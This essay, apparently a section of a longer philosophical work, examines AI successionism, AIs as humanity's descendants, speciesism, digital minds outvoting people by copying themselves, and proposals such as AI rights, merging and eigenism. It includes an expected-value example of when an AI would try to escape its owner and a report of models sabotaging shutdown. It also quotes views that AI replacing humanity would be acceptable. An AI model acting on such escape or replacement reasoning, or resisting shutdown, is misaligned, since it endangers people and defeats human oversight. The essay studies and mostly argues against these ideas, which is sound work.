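This arithmetic matters only if the welfare that beings would enjoy is a reason to create them. On person-affecting views it isn't, because one outcome is better than another only if it is better for somebody, and a being that is never created doesn't miss anything. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, cites the philosopher Jan Narveson, who saw nothing bad in everyone choosing to be childless, even if humanity died out as a result. Narveson's view would permit people to die out this way,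 but it gives them no reason to do so for the sake of machines that don't exist yet.

Shiller would answer with the case of the coal. If possible people have no claims on us, it is hard to explain why it would be wrong to ruin the climate for people who would otherwise never have lived. This is a good reply to the simplest person-affecting view. On a more careful version, nobody has to create anyone, but anyone who does mustn't choose a needlessly bad life over a better one. Burning the coal could then be wrong without 20 lives counting as better than one. This wouldn't fully answer Shiller, though, because if humanity is going to have successors of some kind anyway, the same rule seems to favour those at 80 over those at 50.

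In *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, Beard and Kaczmarek object to the assumption that never existing can't harm possible people. They are answering philosophers who think extinction is less wrong than it seems, but their objection could also help Shiller. If possible humans have a claim to exist, possible machines with feelings presumably do too, and the same resources might support many more machines than humans.

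The contractualist case against Shiller starts from what people could agree to. In T. M. Scanlon's version, an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Elizabeth Finneron-Burns applied this to extinction in 2017. She considered four reasons why extinction might be wrong: it would prevent millions of people from being born, end rational life and civilisation, cause pain and early death, and traumatise people who saw it coming. She accepted only the last two, because only they give existing people grounds for complaint. Torres quotes her as saying that an extinction with no involuntary bad effects on the interests of current people would not be wrong.

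So Shiller's argument shows at most that it would be permissible to let humanity go extinct. Billions of people want children, or at least want their families and countries to continue, and they could reasonably reject a policy of gradually ending humanity. Shiller could reply that he would leave them free to refuse. But then humanity would go extinct only if almost everyone came to want that, and the happiness of the artificial beings would not help show that they should want it.

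### Dying out and being gone

Torres distinguishes going extinct, the process, from being extinct, the state that follows. Torres accepts, with some qualifications, that only the process can be bad, because nobody is left to suffer from being extinct. On that view, a superintelligence killing eight billion people would be horrific, but there would be nothing bad about a voluntary decline over several centuries. Shiller's plan would pass this test if the decline really was voluntary and comfortable.

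Others think that being extinct would be bad too, because of all the good things that would then never happen. The Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick thought that a universal refusal to have children would be the "greatest of conceivable crimes", even though he saw nothing obviously wrong with celibacy. Torres cites an estimate that the universe could support at least 10^58 digital people. On the total view, losing so many possible lives would make extinction without successors a catastrophe, while replacement by happy machines would be extremely good. A planet without humans could therefore be a catastrophe or Shiller's utopia, depending on whether the machines could feel anything.

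In *Between Human Extinction and the Extinction of Good Arguments*, Vilaça (2026) does not dispute Torres's distinction between going extinct and being extinct. He objects that Torres did not review enough philosophers' work before claiming that they lack a robust framework for the subject, and he reports two Google Scholar searches that returned 259 and 174 results. The complaint is fair, since Torres's claim is sweeping, but the number of results doesn't show that any of them contains such a framework. Vilaça also thinks that Torres relies on an imaginary superintelligence instead of evidence about real threats. He rejects the label "digital eugenics" for a paper he wrote with Andrea Lavazza, which asked what might preserve some human value if extinction were already unavoidable. Asking that is very different from recommending extinction. Vilaça also asks why Torres's three families of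 views are the main ones, but concedes that the overview may be a useful introduction.

In *On the survival of humanity* (2017), Frick gives a reason for keeping people that doesn't depend on adding up happy lives. He thinks humanity has final value, or value for its own sake, and that we should cherish and protect such things, which doesn't require making more of them. Someone who loves the *Mona Lisa* wants it to survive, but doesn't want a thousand of them and wouldn't burn it to get 20 better paintings. On this view, comparing total happiness is the wrong way to decide whether to replace humanity.

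In a later paper, *‘Humanity’*, Finneron-Burns finds a gap in Frick's argument. We can protect the Great Sphinx without building another, but people die, so humanity is more like a forest, which survives only if new trees keep growing. Protecting humanity therefore means having more children, though it is unclear how many. Shiller could use this gap to argue that his small communities would be enough. Frick might well answer that he wants humanity to flourish, and that a few thousand people on a reserve would struggle to keep up their science and art. Even so, Frick's view supports preventing extinction much better than it supports having a population of ten billion.

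A defender of replacement can also ask what makes humanity so valuable. Frick mentions language, reason, sensitivity to moral reasons and the ability to create art, all of which the artificial beings would have if Shiller's assumptions hold. Finneron-Burns recognizes that this reasoning could support replacing humanity, and cites Shiller as someone who has drawn that conclusion. She avoids it by including human bodies in her definition of "humanity", so in her view a world of brilliant machines without people would be no better than human extinction. She argues partly that it matters to us that humans are the ones doing these things. Whether this argument succeeds depends on whether loyalty to one's own species is a good reason or a prejudice.

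### A mistake nobody could undo

Nobody has a reliable test for experience in a machine. If the last humans died and the machines felt nothing, nobody would be left to notice the mistake. In 1974, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that when a decision can't be reversed and better information may arrive later, keeping the choice open has value. They had in mind decisions like damming a wild valley, but the reasoning applies at least as well to extinction.

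The case for waiting should persuade even a follower of the total view. Treat 50 and 1,600 as yearly amounts, and suppose the Earth remains habitable for a million years. With a 10% chance that the machines can feel, immediate replacement has an expected value of 160 million. Now suppose that people wait a thousand years, find out whether the machines can feel, and step aside only if they can. The expected value rises to about 205 million, because people will still be living on the planet if the machines feel nothing. The delay uses up only a thousandth of the available time. On these numbers, waiting would be worthwhile even if the answer took 290,000 years. Nick Bostrom made a similar point in 2003, calculating that cutting the risk of an existential catastrophe by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

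One reply is that we may learn nothing by waiting. Shiller himself calls it "very reasonable" to think that we can never know whether anyone has created an artificial mind. In that case, people who waited a thousand years would face the same risk, and there would be a thousand fewer years of benefits if the replacement succeeded. But he also thinks there would be considerable pressure to believe that beings who acted just as we do had experiences, an argument much like Chalmers's thought experiment about replacing neurons. We already make that judgement about animals whose behaviour and brains resemble our own. People who thought this settled the matter would have less reason to wait.

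People might also destroy themselves during the wait and leave no successors. If the chance of that were 0.1% a year, and artificial beings faced no such danger, waiting would be worth it only if the answer came within about 250 years. But a replacement programme could fail too. Rueda imagines generations of people making sacrifices for their successors before an asteroid or a nuclear war ends the project halfway.

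People could be wrong about what successors would value as well as about whether they are conscious. Rueda argues that we may be as bad at imagining the values of enhanced successors as a chimpanzee would be at imagining ours. The welfare of 80 is a human guess about what would make a very different kind of life go well. People already improve the lives of other species without sharing all their tastes, as a defender of replacement could point out, but they can watch how a cow behaves and change its conditions if it looks miserable. By the time anyone understood the successors that well, the people who designed them might be gone.

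Shiller's best answer is that his proposal already includes a long wait. If each generation were half the size of the previous one, it would take about 24 generations, or some 700 years, for ten billion people to fall below a thousand. People could change their minds at almost any point and start having more children. Changing course would work only as long as they could get the land and energy back, and by then most of both would belong to artificial beings with their own plans for them.

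His token communities would also be insurance, because if the machines turned out to have no conscious experience, there would still be people who could have children and rebuild the population. Reserving 1% of the planet's resources for people would reduce the expected value of replacement on the total view by less than 1%, from 160 to about 159 for each human life's worth of resources.

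## Should AI systems count as humanity's descendants?

Shiller's case for replacing people depends on machines having better lives than ours. Another argument for succession relies instead on the claim that AI systems are our children. If they are, their taking over would be more like an inheritance than a conquest, and parents usually leave their property to their children without asking whether the children will be happier than they were.

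Hans Moravec gave an early version of the view that AI systems are humanity's descendants in *Mind Children* (1988). He drew on the chemist Graham Cairns-Smith's suggestion that the first living things were clay crystals. On this account, the crystals came to contain molecules like DNA, which eventually copied themselves without the clay. Moravec thought culture was leaving human bodies behind in the same way. People already pass on much of what they know through language and books, and machines increasingly help keep the culture going. Once machines could maintain and reproduce themselves, he thought, the culture would no longer need people. He expected people to live off the machines' work for a while and then, like aged parents, "silently fade away".

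Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award for work on how machines learn from rewards, also compares AI systems to children. In an interview quoted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, he asked whether parents would want a button that could turn their child off for doing the wrong thing. When asked whether he would be at peace with AIs deciding to wipe out humanity, he said he didn't think there was "anything sacred about human DNA".

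Parents don't want an off switch for their children, but they do lock away the bleach, and they hand over control gradually as they see how each child turns out. They can also rely on long experience of raising children, and even a very badly raised child can't overpower everybody else. Comparing AI systems to children is a decent argument for giving more freedom to an AI that has earned trust, but a terrible one for accepting extermination, since even parents who would give their children everything don't think the children have a right to kill them.

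### Pebbles, novels and machines

The economist Robin Hanson says that AIs are literally our descendants. In *Who Are Your "Descendants"?* (July 2026), he takes the word from the general theory of Darwinian selection, of which evolution through DNA is only one case. In that theory, a thing's descendants are the similar things it causes in the future, which tend to cause more things like themselves. Selection favours this tendency wherever it can. A thing can have descendants by lasting, by making its neighbours more like itself or, most importantly, by creating new things like itself. Hanson thinks that human evolution has been mainly cultural for hundreds of thousands of years, so on his view a childless teacher whose pupils pick up her habits has descendants.

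Hanson accepts that this definition is broad. If you kick a pebble into other pebbles and they roll the same way, they are technically your descendants, but poor ones, because they share few of your features and friction soon stops them. A computer virus that can alter its own copies might have a longer line of descendants. Novels can also have descendants by inspiring similar novels, though they depend on people to reproduce far more than people depend on them.

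Hanson thinks the descendants most worth indulging are those that inherit the most from you, most need your support, do the least harm to your other descendants, and seem most likely to spread in a wide range of circumstances. He expects advanced AIs to do very well by this standard because they are already inheriting nearly everything they can from our culture and will often have bodies like ours. They won't have our DNA, but he regards DNA as a temporary way of storing traits.

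He also says that evolved beings are wary of rivals that exist alongside them, even similar ones, but indulge their descendants, even very different ones. Because future AIs don't exist yet, he counts them as descendants rather than rivals.

Some of Hanson's readers objected that biologists use "descendant" only for biological offspring. That dispute is about a word, and winning it wouldn't help him much. A much more damaging objection is that he never shows why anybody should care about descendants in his sense. Instinct and tradition lead many people to care about having human descendants, but that concern need not extend to everything else that fits his definition. Evolution would favour men who donated sperm as often as they could. Hardly any men want to do this, and those who don't aren't making a mistake. Natural selection can explain people's desires, but it doesn't give them a reason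 to want whatever spreads their traits.

AIs also do worse by Hanson's own standard than he suggests. A superintelligence would hardly need our support, and if it displaced our grandchildren, it would harm our other descendants. The theory gives no reason to expect AI to be kind to us in return. Evolved beings indulge their descendants, but people would be the AI's ancestors and its rivals for land and electricity. Dan Hendrycks starts from much the same theory of selection and expects AI to be selfish. Hanson has argued elsewhere that shared laws and property rights would protect people, as they now protect the retired, but that protection would depend on who enforces the laws, not on descent.

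Hanson makes a better argument about the distant future in "Most AI Fear Is Future Fear" (2023). He argued that much of what people fear about AI is change, which would also make our human descendants strange to us. A devout farmer from 1500 might be appalled by a modern Dutch family, and the people of the year 12,000 may have less in common with us than a chatbot trained on our books. Anyone happy to leave the world to those people can't object to AI merely because it is different, though they can still object to how the change would happen. The farmer raised his children and argued with them, as they did with their own, so each generation had some influence on the next. A rapid replacement by AI could deny most living people that influence.

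### What would make a successor worthy?

Daniel Faggella, an entrepreneur who runs an AI research business and hosts the podcast The Trajectory, has a stricter standard for descendants. An article excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society quotes his view that the aim of advanced AI should be to create a "worthy successor", an intelligence so powerful and wise that "you would gladly prefer that it (not humanity)" decide the future of life.

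According to WIRED's report on a symposium Faggella held in San Francisco in 2025, an AI would have to be conscious to qualify as a successor, and it would need what he calls autopoiesis, the ability to keep evolving and generating new kinds of experience. Faggella thinks most of what is valuable in the universe remains undiscovered, and that a successor's job would be to find it. He calls what such a being would expand "potentia", which Shapiro (2026), in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, tentatively interprets as "the spark of life".

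Shapiro reports that Faggella thinks people have a moral duty to bring about a superior species and then step aside. Faggella doesn't want them to hurry, and he told the San Francisco audience that the present race to build AI was reckless. Stepping aside could mean a comfortable retirement or extinction, because his definition concerns who decides the future of life, not who gets to live in it. For example, an AI could explore the galaxy and leave the Earth to us.

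Guests on Faggella's podcast, The Trajectory, have different ideas of what would qualify. The title of the *Martin Rees* episode gives the British cosmologist's position as "If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside". In the *Robin Hanson* episode, Hanson says a successor must be adaptive, and warns that our civilisation is becoming less so and will probably collapse. A machine that spread from star to star without being conscious might meet Hanson's condition but would fail Rees's.

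The definition also depends heavily on who "you" are. Faggella might gladly prefer an AI that a nurse in Lima would hate. No AI is likely to qualify soon if everyone has to prefer it, but if only its builders have to, a few thousand people could give away the future of billions of others.

### The people who hold these views

In September 2025 Faggella held another symposium, at the New York Academy of Sciences. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (28 May 2026) describes an invitation-only audience that included people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. Faggella compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch that carries it, and asked whether AI might carry it further. The audience applauded loudly. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, said he wanted AI to remain a tool. Faggella told him this was probably the only room in the country where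 most people disagreed with him.

A researcher from a major AI company told a reporter over drinks that it would be okay if humans didn't survive. He reasoned that the human spirit would in a sense live on, because AIs had learned from human writing. This is a casual version of Hanson's argument. But preserving something of people does not justify their deaths, just as a novelist's surviving books would not excuse her murder.

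Vox calls successionism highly influential and "not a fringe view". The San Francisco event had about 100 guests, according to Today's General Counsel's *AI Experts Gather to Brainstorm Humanity's Future* (2025). The guest list shows that some people at the leading laboratories are interested in the view, but not how many agree with it. Shapiro, who used to hold the view, describes its supporters as a small but growing group. Andrew Critch, who named successionism, recalled in 2023 that over 5% of the AI professionals he had talked to about human extinction thought it would be morally okay for AI to cause it, and that about another 5% thought it would be good. His figures come from his own conversations, not a survey, but even one in ten would be a worrying proportion among people who build the technology.

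Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, cites a much higher estimate, by Teslo, that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports handover. That estimate doesn't measure support for successionism, since someone can support handover without being a successionist.

Émile Torres (2026) argues in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* that the label "AI successionism" leaves out a larger group. Many people in Silicon Valley, Torres says, reject replacement by separate AIs but want transformed humans, such as minds uploaded to computers, to take over from our biological species. Torres calls this view pro-extinctionist too, though someone who expects to be one of the uploaded minds would presumably call it survival.

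### Is it a prejudice to prefer people?

Google co-founder Larry Page accused Elon Musk of "speciesism" in 2015 because Musk didn't want digital minds to take over, according to Vox. The psychologist Richard Ryder coined the word in 1970, and the philosopher Peter Singer made it famous in *Animal Liberation* (1975). Singer compared speciesism to racism because both give extra weight to the interests of one's own group. On this view, being human is no better a reason for giving someone's interests extra weight than being white.

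In "The Human Prejudice", an essay published posthumously in 2006, Bernard Williams answered the charge that favoring humans is a prejudice. He thought people could care specially about human beings without claiming that humans are important to the universe. He argued that the universe has no point of view from which to rank humans above or below anything else, and that our values come from the fact that humans matter to humans.

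Williams also saw a difference between favoring human beings and racism. Racists rarely treat "he's white" as a sufficient reason. When pressed, they usually make false claims about other people's intelligence or character. But "she's a human being" is a good reason to pull a stranger out of a river, and it needs no false claims to support it. Williams also imagined wise and benevolent aliens who come to rule the Earth and conclude that it would be better to remove us. If a human being argued for going along with them, he thought, the only question left to ask would be "Which side are you on?"

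Singer replied that people ask the same question in wars and ethnic conflicts to silence doubters. A white South African could have asked it of a neighbour who opposed apartheid. He is right that loyalty can't excuse everything, but apartheid took votes, land and freedom from people who already had a claim to them. Humans who refuse to die out for machines that nobody has built take nothing from anyone.

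The answer changes once digital minds exist and can suffer. A mother may rescue her daughter from a fire before a stranger's child, but she may not take a stranger's kidney because her daughter needs one. Similarly, partiality toward humans can justify people in keeping their place in the world, but not in tormenting digital minds for entertainment. Williams's view is compatible with this limit, since he thought human sympathy could properly extend to animals.

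Nina Panickssery makes a more personal defence in *why i am not a successionist*. She agrees it would be hard to justify a definition of value that required biological humans. But she prefers her own kind, much as she prefers her relatives to random people with similar traits, and says biology hardwired this into her. Biology doesn't justify her view any better than it did Hanson's, because it may also incline people to distrust foreigners. But Panickssery relies on it less than he does, because she is explaining an attachment she already has, while Hanson wants people to extend theirs to something new.

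### A better forest

In "Rescuing Conservatism" (2011), the socialist philosopher G. A. Cohen argued that people have reason to preserve an existing valuable thing even if they could replace it with something somewhat better. His argument doesn't depend on taking sides. If the only aim were to have as much value as possible, it would make sense to discard a valuable thing whenever a better one could take its place. Cohen thought that anyone who reasons this way misunderstands what it is to value something. He distinguished valuing a thing for its own particular worth, as an art lover values a painting, from valuing it because of a personal connection, as he valued an old eraser that he had used for decades and wouldn't have swapped for a better one.

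Both kinds of attachment apply to humanity, which has great worth and is ours. Like Frick's appeal to final value, they give us a reason to refuse an upgrade. But Cohen was defending a bias, not an absolute rule, so a large enough improvement could outweigh it. He also didn't want to conserve injustice, and a defender of replacement could say that human cruelty is something we shouldn't keep. The bias would also protect digital minds once they existed, because a company that wanted to delete a million contented minds to make room for a better model would be treating them, too, as containers for value.

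Rudolf Laine separates successionism about control from successionism about experience, and uses a forest to illustrate what could be lost if machines replaced people. A "forest successionist" meets you on a walk and offers to replace the trees with plastic plants and the birds with drones. You say that you like real plants because they grow, smell nice and rustle in the wind. He promises plastic ones that do all of this even more, and accuses you of depriving future generations. Laine argues that people can't list everything they value about a forest, still less about love or happiness, so a machine that maximised the items on the list could destroy the rest before anybody noticed.

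One of his readers replied that Laine had made it too easy by choosing plastic. The reader imagined living trees instead, as tall as redwoods, with natural handholds for climbing and walkways between them. Some of the trees grow peaches. Fireflies and glowing mushrooms light the paths at night, the wolves never attack people, and there are no mosquitoes. Most American forests are already a poor remnant. Loggers have cut 96% of the old-growth redwoods on the West Coast, and a fungus has nearly wiped out the American chestnut. The reader wouldn't replace every forest, since variety is valuable too, but would gladly replace many of the worse ones.

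This is a good objection, because the improved forest might be better, and anyone who rules that out in advance is just defending whatever happens to exist. But the argument is easier to accept for forests than for humanity. People could walk in the new forest and correct any mistakes, but they couldn't correct mistakes after replacing themselves. The new forest also keeps what people love about forests and removes the mosquitoes. The human equivalent would be curing dementia, or perhaps making people kinder, and neither requires replacing anyone with a machine.

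### Why the idea appeals

In "The Memetics of AI Successionism" (2025), Jan Kulveit, lead author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, tried to explain why the idea of AI replacing humanity appeals to some people. Someone who builds AI and also believes it might kill everybody is in a painful position. They could quit, or decide that the danger is exaggerated. They could also come to believe that replacement by AI would be good, heroic or inevitable, which would let them carry on and feel proud of their work. Kulveit expects ideas that relieve this discomfort to spread, whether or not anyone designs them to. Comparing AI to children is especially likely to relieve it, because the comparison makes a possible catastrophe seem like one generation succeeding another.

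If Kulveit's explanation is right, the number of AI researchers who find successionism convincing is poor evidence for it, because they would be drawn to it whether or not it was true. The explanation doesn't show that successionism is false. People can believe something because it is comforting and still be right, and the belief that humans are irreplaceable is comforting too.

### What would make an heir?

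Hanson's definition counts any shared traits, so under it an heir and a pebble differ only in degree. Shared values seem more important. Danaher, who wants people to create artificial offspring, says they should experience the world in a similar way to us, have similar interests and share a framework of values. He would also like them to be much less prone to disease. He thinks a bond like that between parent and child might be an advantage but perhaps isn't essential.

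A model can learn about human values without sharing them. Training on our books teaches it what people think about honesty, but a little extra training can still turn it hostile, as happened with GPT-4o. Sharing our values wouldn't be enough by itself to make an AI our descendant, since a stranger may agree with you about everything and still not be your heir.

Memory adds a connection to particular people. An AI could remember what the dead wrote and did, and take up projects they left unfinished. This would also partly answer Dean Ball's point that people made their own history. But memory isn't enough to make something a descendant, since a library stores memories too, and a conqueror could keep records of a people he had destroyed.

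Relationships probably matter more than Danaher allows. Adopted children inherit none of their adoptive parents' DNA, but they are clearly real heirs. This is mostly because they and their parents have lived together for years and come to care about each other. Some people may eventually have that sort of relationship with an AI. That would give them a good reason to leave it their savings, but it would not give the AI a claim on anyone else's.

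An AI would also need people's consent to inherit the world from them. In 1882 a New York teenager named Elmer Palmer poisoned his grandfather, who had left him most of his property and might have been about to change his will. Although Elmer was a descendant, had lived with his grandfather and had a valid will in his favour, the state's highest court ruled in 1889 that he couldn't inherit, because nobody should profit from his own crime. An AI that seized the world by force would have no better claim than Elmer, however much of our culture it carried. Even people who willingly named an AI as their heir would need to remain free to change their minds for as long as they lived, as Elmer's grandfather should have been.

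## Could people and a larger population of digital minds share the world?

Even if people refuse to leave the world to AI, they could end up sharing it with a great many digital minds. Shulman and Bostrom (2020) warn in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that applying our ordinary rules of fairness could then be disastrous for people, because those rules assume that everyone has roughly human needs and that nobody can reproduce very quickly.

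A "super-beneficiary" is a being that gets far more wellbeing from the same resources than a person can. A digital mind might be one partly because it could be cheap to keep, since it needs no housing or transport. It might also think thousands of times as fast as we do, and so have thousands of years of experience in a single year. And it might feel more pleasure. Animals evolved pains stronger than their pleasures because a few seconds in a fire can end an animal's chances of reproducing, while no single meal matters nearly as much. An engineer could give a digital mind pleasures as strong as the worst pains.

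Shulman and Bostrom also count fast copying as a way to become a super-beneficiary. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that this confuses one mind that outweighs a person with many minds that do so together. The two cause different problems, because a thousand ordinary digital minds could win an election, while a single blissful one would have only one vote, however much it would benefit from people's resources.

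### A thousand and one copies

If a town had 1,000 people and one AI, each with one vote, the AI could make 1,001 copies of itself the night before an election and win by 1,002 votes to 1,000. A human party could also try to gain votes by having more children, but it would have to wait 18 years, and the children might vote for another party.

Equal shares would fail to support people too. If the town spends $20 million a year on a basic income, each person gets about $20,000. If the AI copies itself until there are 99,000 digital minds, everyone gets $200. That is enough for a copy that costs $55 a year to run, but not for a person to live on. Paying according to need would be even worse for people, because the $55 that would keep a person alive for a day would run a copy for a year.

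The town could reserve votes and incomes for humans, but that might be no better than reserving them for one race if the digital minds are our moral equals. Shulman and Bostrom suggest asking whether we would accept the same rule for people in the same position. If parents could make a baby from garden waste every few minutes, governments would surely limit how many they made. So a limit on copying digital minds needn't be prejudice against them.

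One such limit would require an AI to post a bond covering the cost of each copy before making it. That would protect the basic income but not the election, because a rich AI could afford 1,001 bonds. A quota would protect both, but inspectors would have to find copies hidden in data centres abroad, and an illegal copy would have done nothing wrong. Under its one-child policy, China denied many second children the registration they needed for school and healthcare, punishing them for what their parents had done.

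Shulman and Bostrom also suggest that whoever makes copies should share a vote with them. The AI and its 1,001 copies would then have one vote and lose by 1,000 to 1, so copying itself wouldn't help the AI win. This is fair while the copies are nearly identical. But ten years later, one copy might run a school and another might despise the school's politics, and they would still have to share a vote, which we don't ask of identical twins. The town could give each copy its own vote after 18 years of separate life, but that would only delay the copies outvoting people.

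Separate chambers would protect people for longer. Humans would elect one and digital minds the other, and a law would need a majority in both, so digital minds could not outvote people by making more copies. The two chambers could deadlock, however. The 1960 constitution of Cyprus required separate majorities of Greek and Turkish Cypriot representatives for tax laws. The two groups deadlocked over taxes the following year, and the power-sharing government collapsed amid fighting in December 1963. Having copies share votes is the better rule while digital minds are new, and separate chambers become more useful as the copies become more different from one another.

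Shulman and Bostrom think a compromise over resources could suit both sides. If super-beneficiaries got 99.99% of everything and people got 0.01%, a follower of the total view would lose almost nothing, and people could still be extremely rich, provided that digital minds had made the world rich enough. In an economy ten times the size of today's, though, 0.01% would be only a thousandth of what people have now. The economy would have to grow 10,000-fold for that share to reach today's level, which would take about 56 years even at 18% a year. Until then, people would need a much larger share to avoid becoming poorer.

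Somebody would also have to enforce the deal once people were a tiny minority. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a majority of happy digital minds who want to uphold it. They recognise that this resembles engineering children to respect their parents, but reply that programmers have to give a digital mind some preferences anyway. That is true, but a company could use the same argument to justify designing minds that enjoy working without pay.

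### Not building them

In 2021 the philosopher Thomas Metzinger called for a global ban until 2050 on research that aims to create artificial consciousness or knowingly risks creating it. He feared that people might cause suffering on an enormous scale before they understood what they had done. The risk is greater because a digital mind that suffers could be copied a million times overnight.

Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, doesn't want AI to even seem conscious. In *Seemingly conscious AI is coming*, Suleyman (2025) called the debate about whether AI is conscious a distraction, because people who believe it is will campaign for AI rights either way. In a passage quoted by the programmer Willison (2025), he asked for AI that never claims to feel jealousy or to suffer. In *We mustn't let AI hack our empathy circuits*, Suleyman (2026) added that AI agents should have no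 legal personhood and no part in elections, which would prevent them from outvoting people even if they outnumbered them.

In *A warning about 'model welfare'*, Suleyman (2026) later attacked Anthropic for training Claude on a document that calls Claude's moral status uncertain. He thinks a superintelligence would already be hard to control, and that believing it had rights would make it harder. Suleyman has a commercial interest here, since Microsoft competes with Anthropic and is also one of its biggest customers, as the Los Angeles Times' *Can AI bots become conscious?* (2026) points out.

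Suleyman also fears how many digital minds there could be. In Mint's *Humanity's choices on AI today will shape the future*, he responds to the philosopher Will MacAskill, who expects the combined interests of digital minds to outweigh those of all humans within a few years of the first one. Suleyman calls that unacceptable. But if MacAskill's prediction is right, this objection helps only before the first digital mind exists, as a reason not to create it.

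The main difficulty with a ban is that there is no reliable test for experience, so nobody could tell whether a laboratory had broken Metzinger's rule. Suleyman's rule is easier to check, but following it could hide whether a system has experiences, just as a hospital that trained its patients never to mention pain would get no complaints even from those who were suffering. *If we say AIs deserve rights, it could start to believe it* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that in November Suleyman called for all AI development to stop if consciousness began to emerge in training. A company that had followed his earlier advice would have trained away one possible, though weak, sign of consciousness.

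Companies also have customers who want AI that seems to care about them. The same article cites an MIT study in which one in five American adults had had an intimate encounter with AI.

### Rights without votes

Peter Salib, a law professor, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher, proposed almost the opposite in "AI Rights for Human Safety" (2024). They argued that people and a powerful AI with different goals could each have reason to strike first, since the AI expects people to switch it off and people expect it to resist. They would let AI systems own property, make contracts and sue for damages, so that both sides would gain more from trade than from fighting. This argument doesn't require the AI to be conscious.

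Suppose an AI earns $100 a year for its owner and keeps none of it. It has a 10% chance of escaping and keeping all its future earnings, and if it fails, its owner will delete it. Trying to escape is the better choice because the AI has nothing to lose. If the law lets it keep $20 a year, staying is better, because a 10% chance of $100 a year is worth $10 a year. But if the AI improves until its chance of escape is 30%, staying is better only if it keeps more than $30 a year.

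As AI becomes more powerful, people would therefore have to offer it more to keep the peace, while they may have less and less to offer. A superintelligence would gain very little by trading with people whose work it could easily replace. The main weakness of Salib and Goldstein's proposal is that the rights they recommend might keep the peace with AI systems about as strong as people, but are much less likely to do so with far stronger ones.

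*Prudential rights for strategically capable AI* (2026) argues that if companies keep deploying systems that can threaten or bargain, and nobody has a credible way to control them, granting them a set of "quasi-rights" is a rational way to reduce the risk of conflict. Suleyman thinks rights would instead create a rival for computing power. He cites tests in which some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism up to 97% of the time, but nobody had granted those models rights. His warning is most convincing for weak systems, since giving property to an AI that can't threaten anyone doesn't reduce the risk of conflict and might help it become a threat.

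Property does have one great advantage over votes, because an AI that copies itself creates more voters but no more money. An AI with $1,000 that makes 999 copies of itself has to divide the money, leaving each with $1. Companies already own property and sue people without voting, so the law has a model to follow, though companies also show how much political influence money can buy.

### Joining them

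In *The Merge* (2017), Altman argued that two species that both want to dominate the planet will come into conflict, and that "a merge is probably our best-case scenario". He saw the alternative as people being "the biological bootloader for digital intelligence", a bootloader being the small program that starts a computer and is then no longer needed. Merging, he thought, could mean putting electrodes in our brains or just becoming close friends with a chatbot. He thought it had already begun, with people taking direction from their phones. Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* similarly says it is hard to imagine people keeping their hold on the world without some fusion with machines.

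Torres (2026), in *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*, replies that merging with AI means replacing people. Uploaded people would have no bodies, would never age and could share memories so freely that the boundaries between them dissolved, so Torres would classify them as a new species. Torres also expects the rich to keep the technology for themselves. Torres reports that Altman has signed up to have his brain uploaded when he dies, but in May 2026 Altman wrote that OpenAI wanted to build tools to elevate people and not "entities to replace them".

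Whether a person would survive merging with a machine depends on how it is done. Some people with Parkinson's disease already have electrodes in their brains, and nobody thinks they have been replaced. But if a dying woman were uploaded by a scan that left her brain unharmed, she would still be dying, even as she watched her copy announce that the procedure had worked. If her neurons were instead replaced gradually with artificial ones, she would never exist alongside a copy, and she might well survive. If everyone did this, every person could survive even though no biological humans were left.

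Even if everyone survived the merge, it wouldn't solve the problem of numbers, because an uploaded mayor could also make 1,001 copies of themselves. Anyone who chose to keep their own brain would then be outnumbered by former humans as well as by AI.

### Caring more about those close to you

Hendrycks (2026), in *Eigenism*, rejects the idea that every mind should count equally. Instead, an agent should multiply each being's wellbeing (w) by its connectedness to the agent (c), then add up the results:

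S = Σ c × w

Connectedness is the share of the agent's "pattern" that a being carries, meaning the memories, values, relationships and projects that make the agent who it is. If several beings carry the same piece, they divide the credit for it. Hendrycks offers these rough estimates for a typical person:

| Being | Connectedness |
|---|---|
| Yourself | 0.577 |
| Spouse | 0.093 |
| Close AI companion, if it can feel | 0.070 |
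| Best friend | 0.020 |
| All 7.8 billion strangers abroad, together | 0.005 |
| Family dog | 0.004 |

An AI with a wellbeing of 80 that carries the whole of its own pattern contributes 1 × 80 = 80. If it makes 999 copies, each of the 1,000 gets a thousandth of the credit, and together they contribute 1,000 × 0.001 × 80, which is still 80. Neither making the copies nor deleting them changes the total. Hendrycks compares deleting them to shredding 999 of the last thousand copies of *Hamlet*. The arithmetic is the same as giving an AI and its copies one vote to share.

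A copy of *Hamlet* feels nothing when it is shredded, but a copy of a mind might suffer. If the thousand copies are in agony, at −80 each, their total under eigenism is still −80, no worse than one mind in agony. That seems very unfair to the other 999. Bostrom argued in 2006 that two identical brains in the same state contain twice as much experience as one, and if he is right, a thousand suffering copies contain a thousand times the suffering. A defender could say that a copy which accepts eigenism won't mind deletion because its pattern lives on. This may be a good answer to the worry about deletion, but it doesn't address the copies' pain.

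Hendrycks expects copies to become separate individuals as they gather their own memories, and thinks they may then have reason to resist deletion. The unfairness therefore mainly affects copies that exist for only an hour, which could be most of them. He also says that dividing the credit isn't essential to eigenism, but without that division, a thousand happy copies would again count for a thousand times as much as one.

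Hendrycks uses the same division to argue against replacing people with many barely contented machines. Suppose 1,000 people have a wellbeing of 80 each, and a fifth of their community's pattern is generic, such as its language. Their sum is 80. If 9,000 AIs with a wellbeing of 1 arrive and share only the generic fifth, they get nine-tenths of the credit for it, and the sum falls to about 66. But if the newcomers are happier than the people, the sum rises. If they replace the people entirely and each has a wellbeing above 400, the sum is still higher than before. Eigenism is therefore a strong defence against large numbers of barely contented machines, but a weaker one if the machines are super-beneficiaries who share our language.

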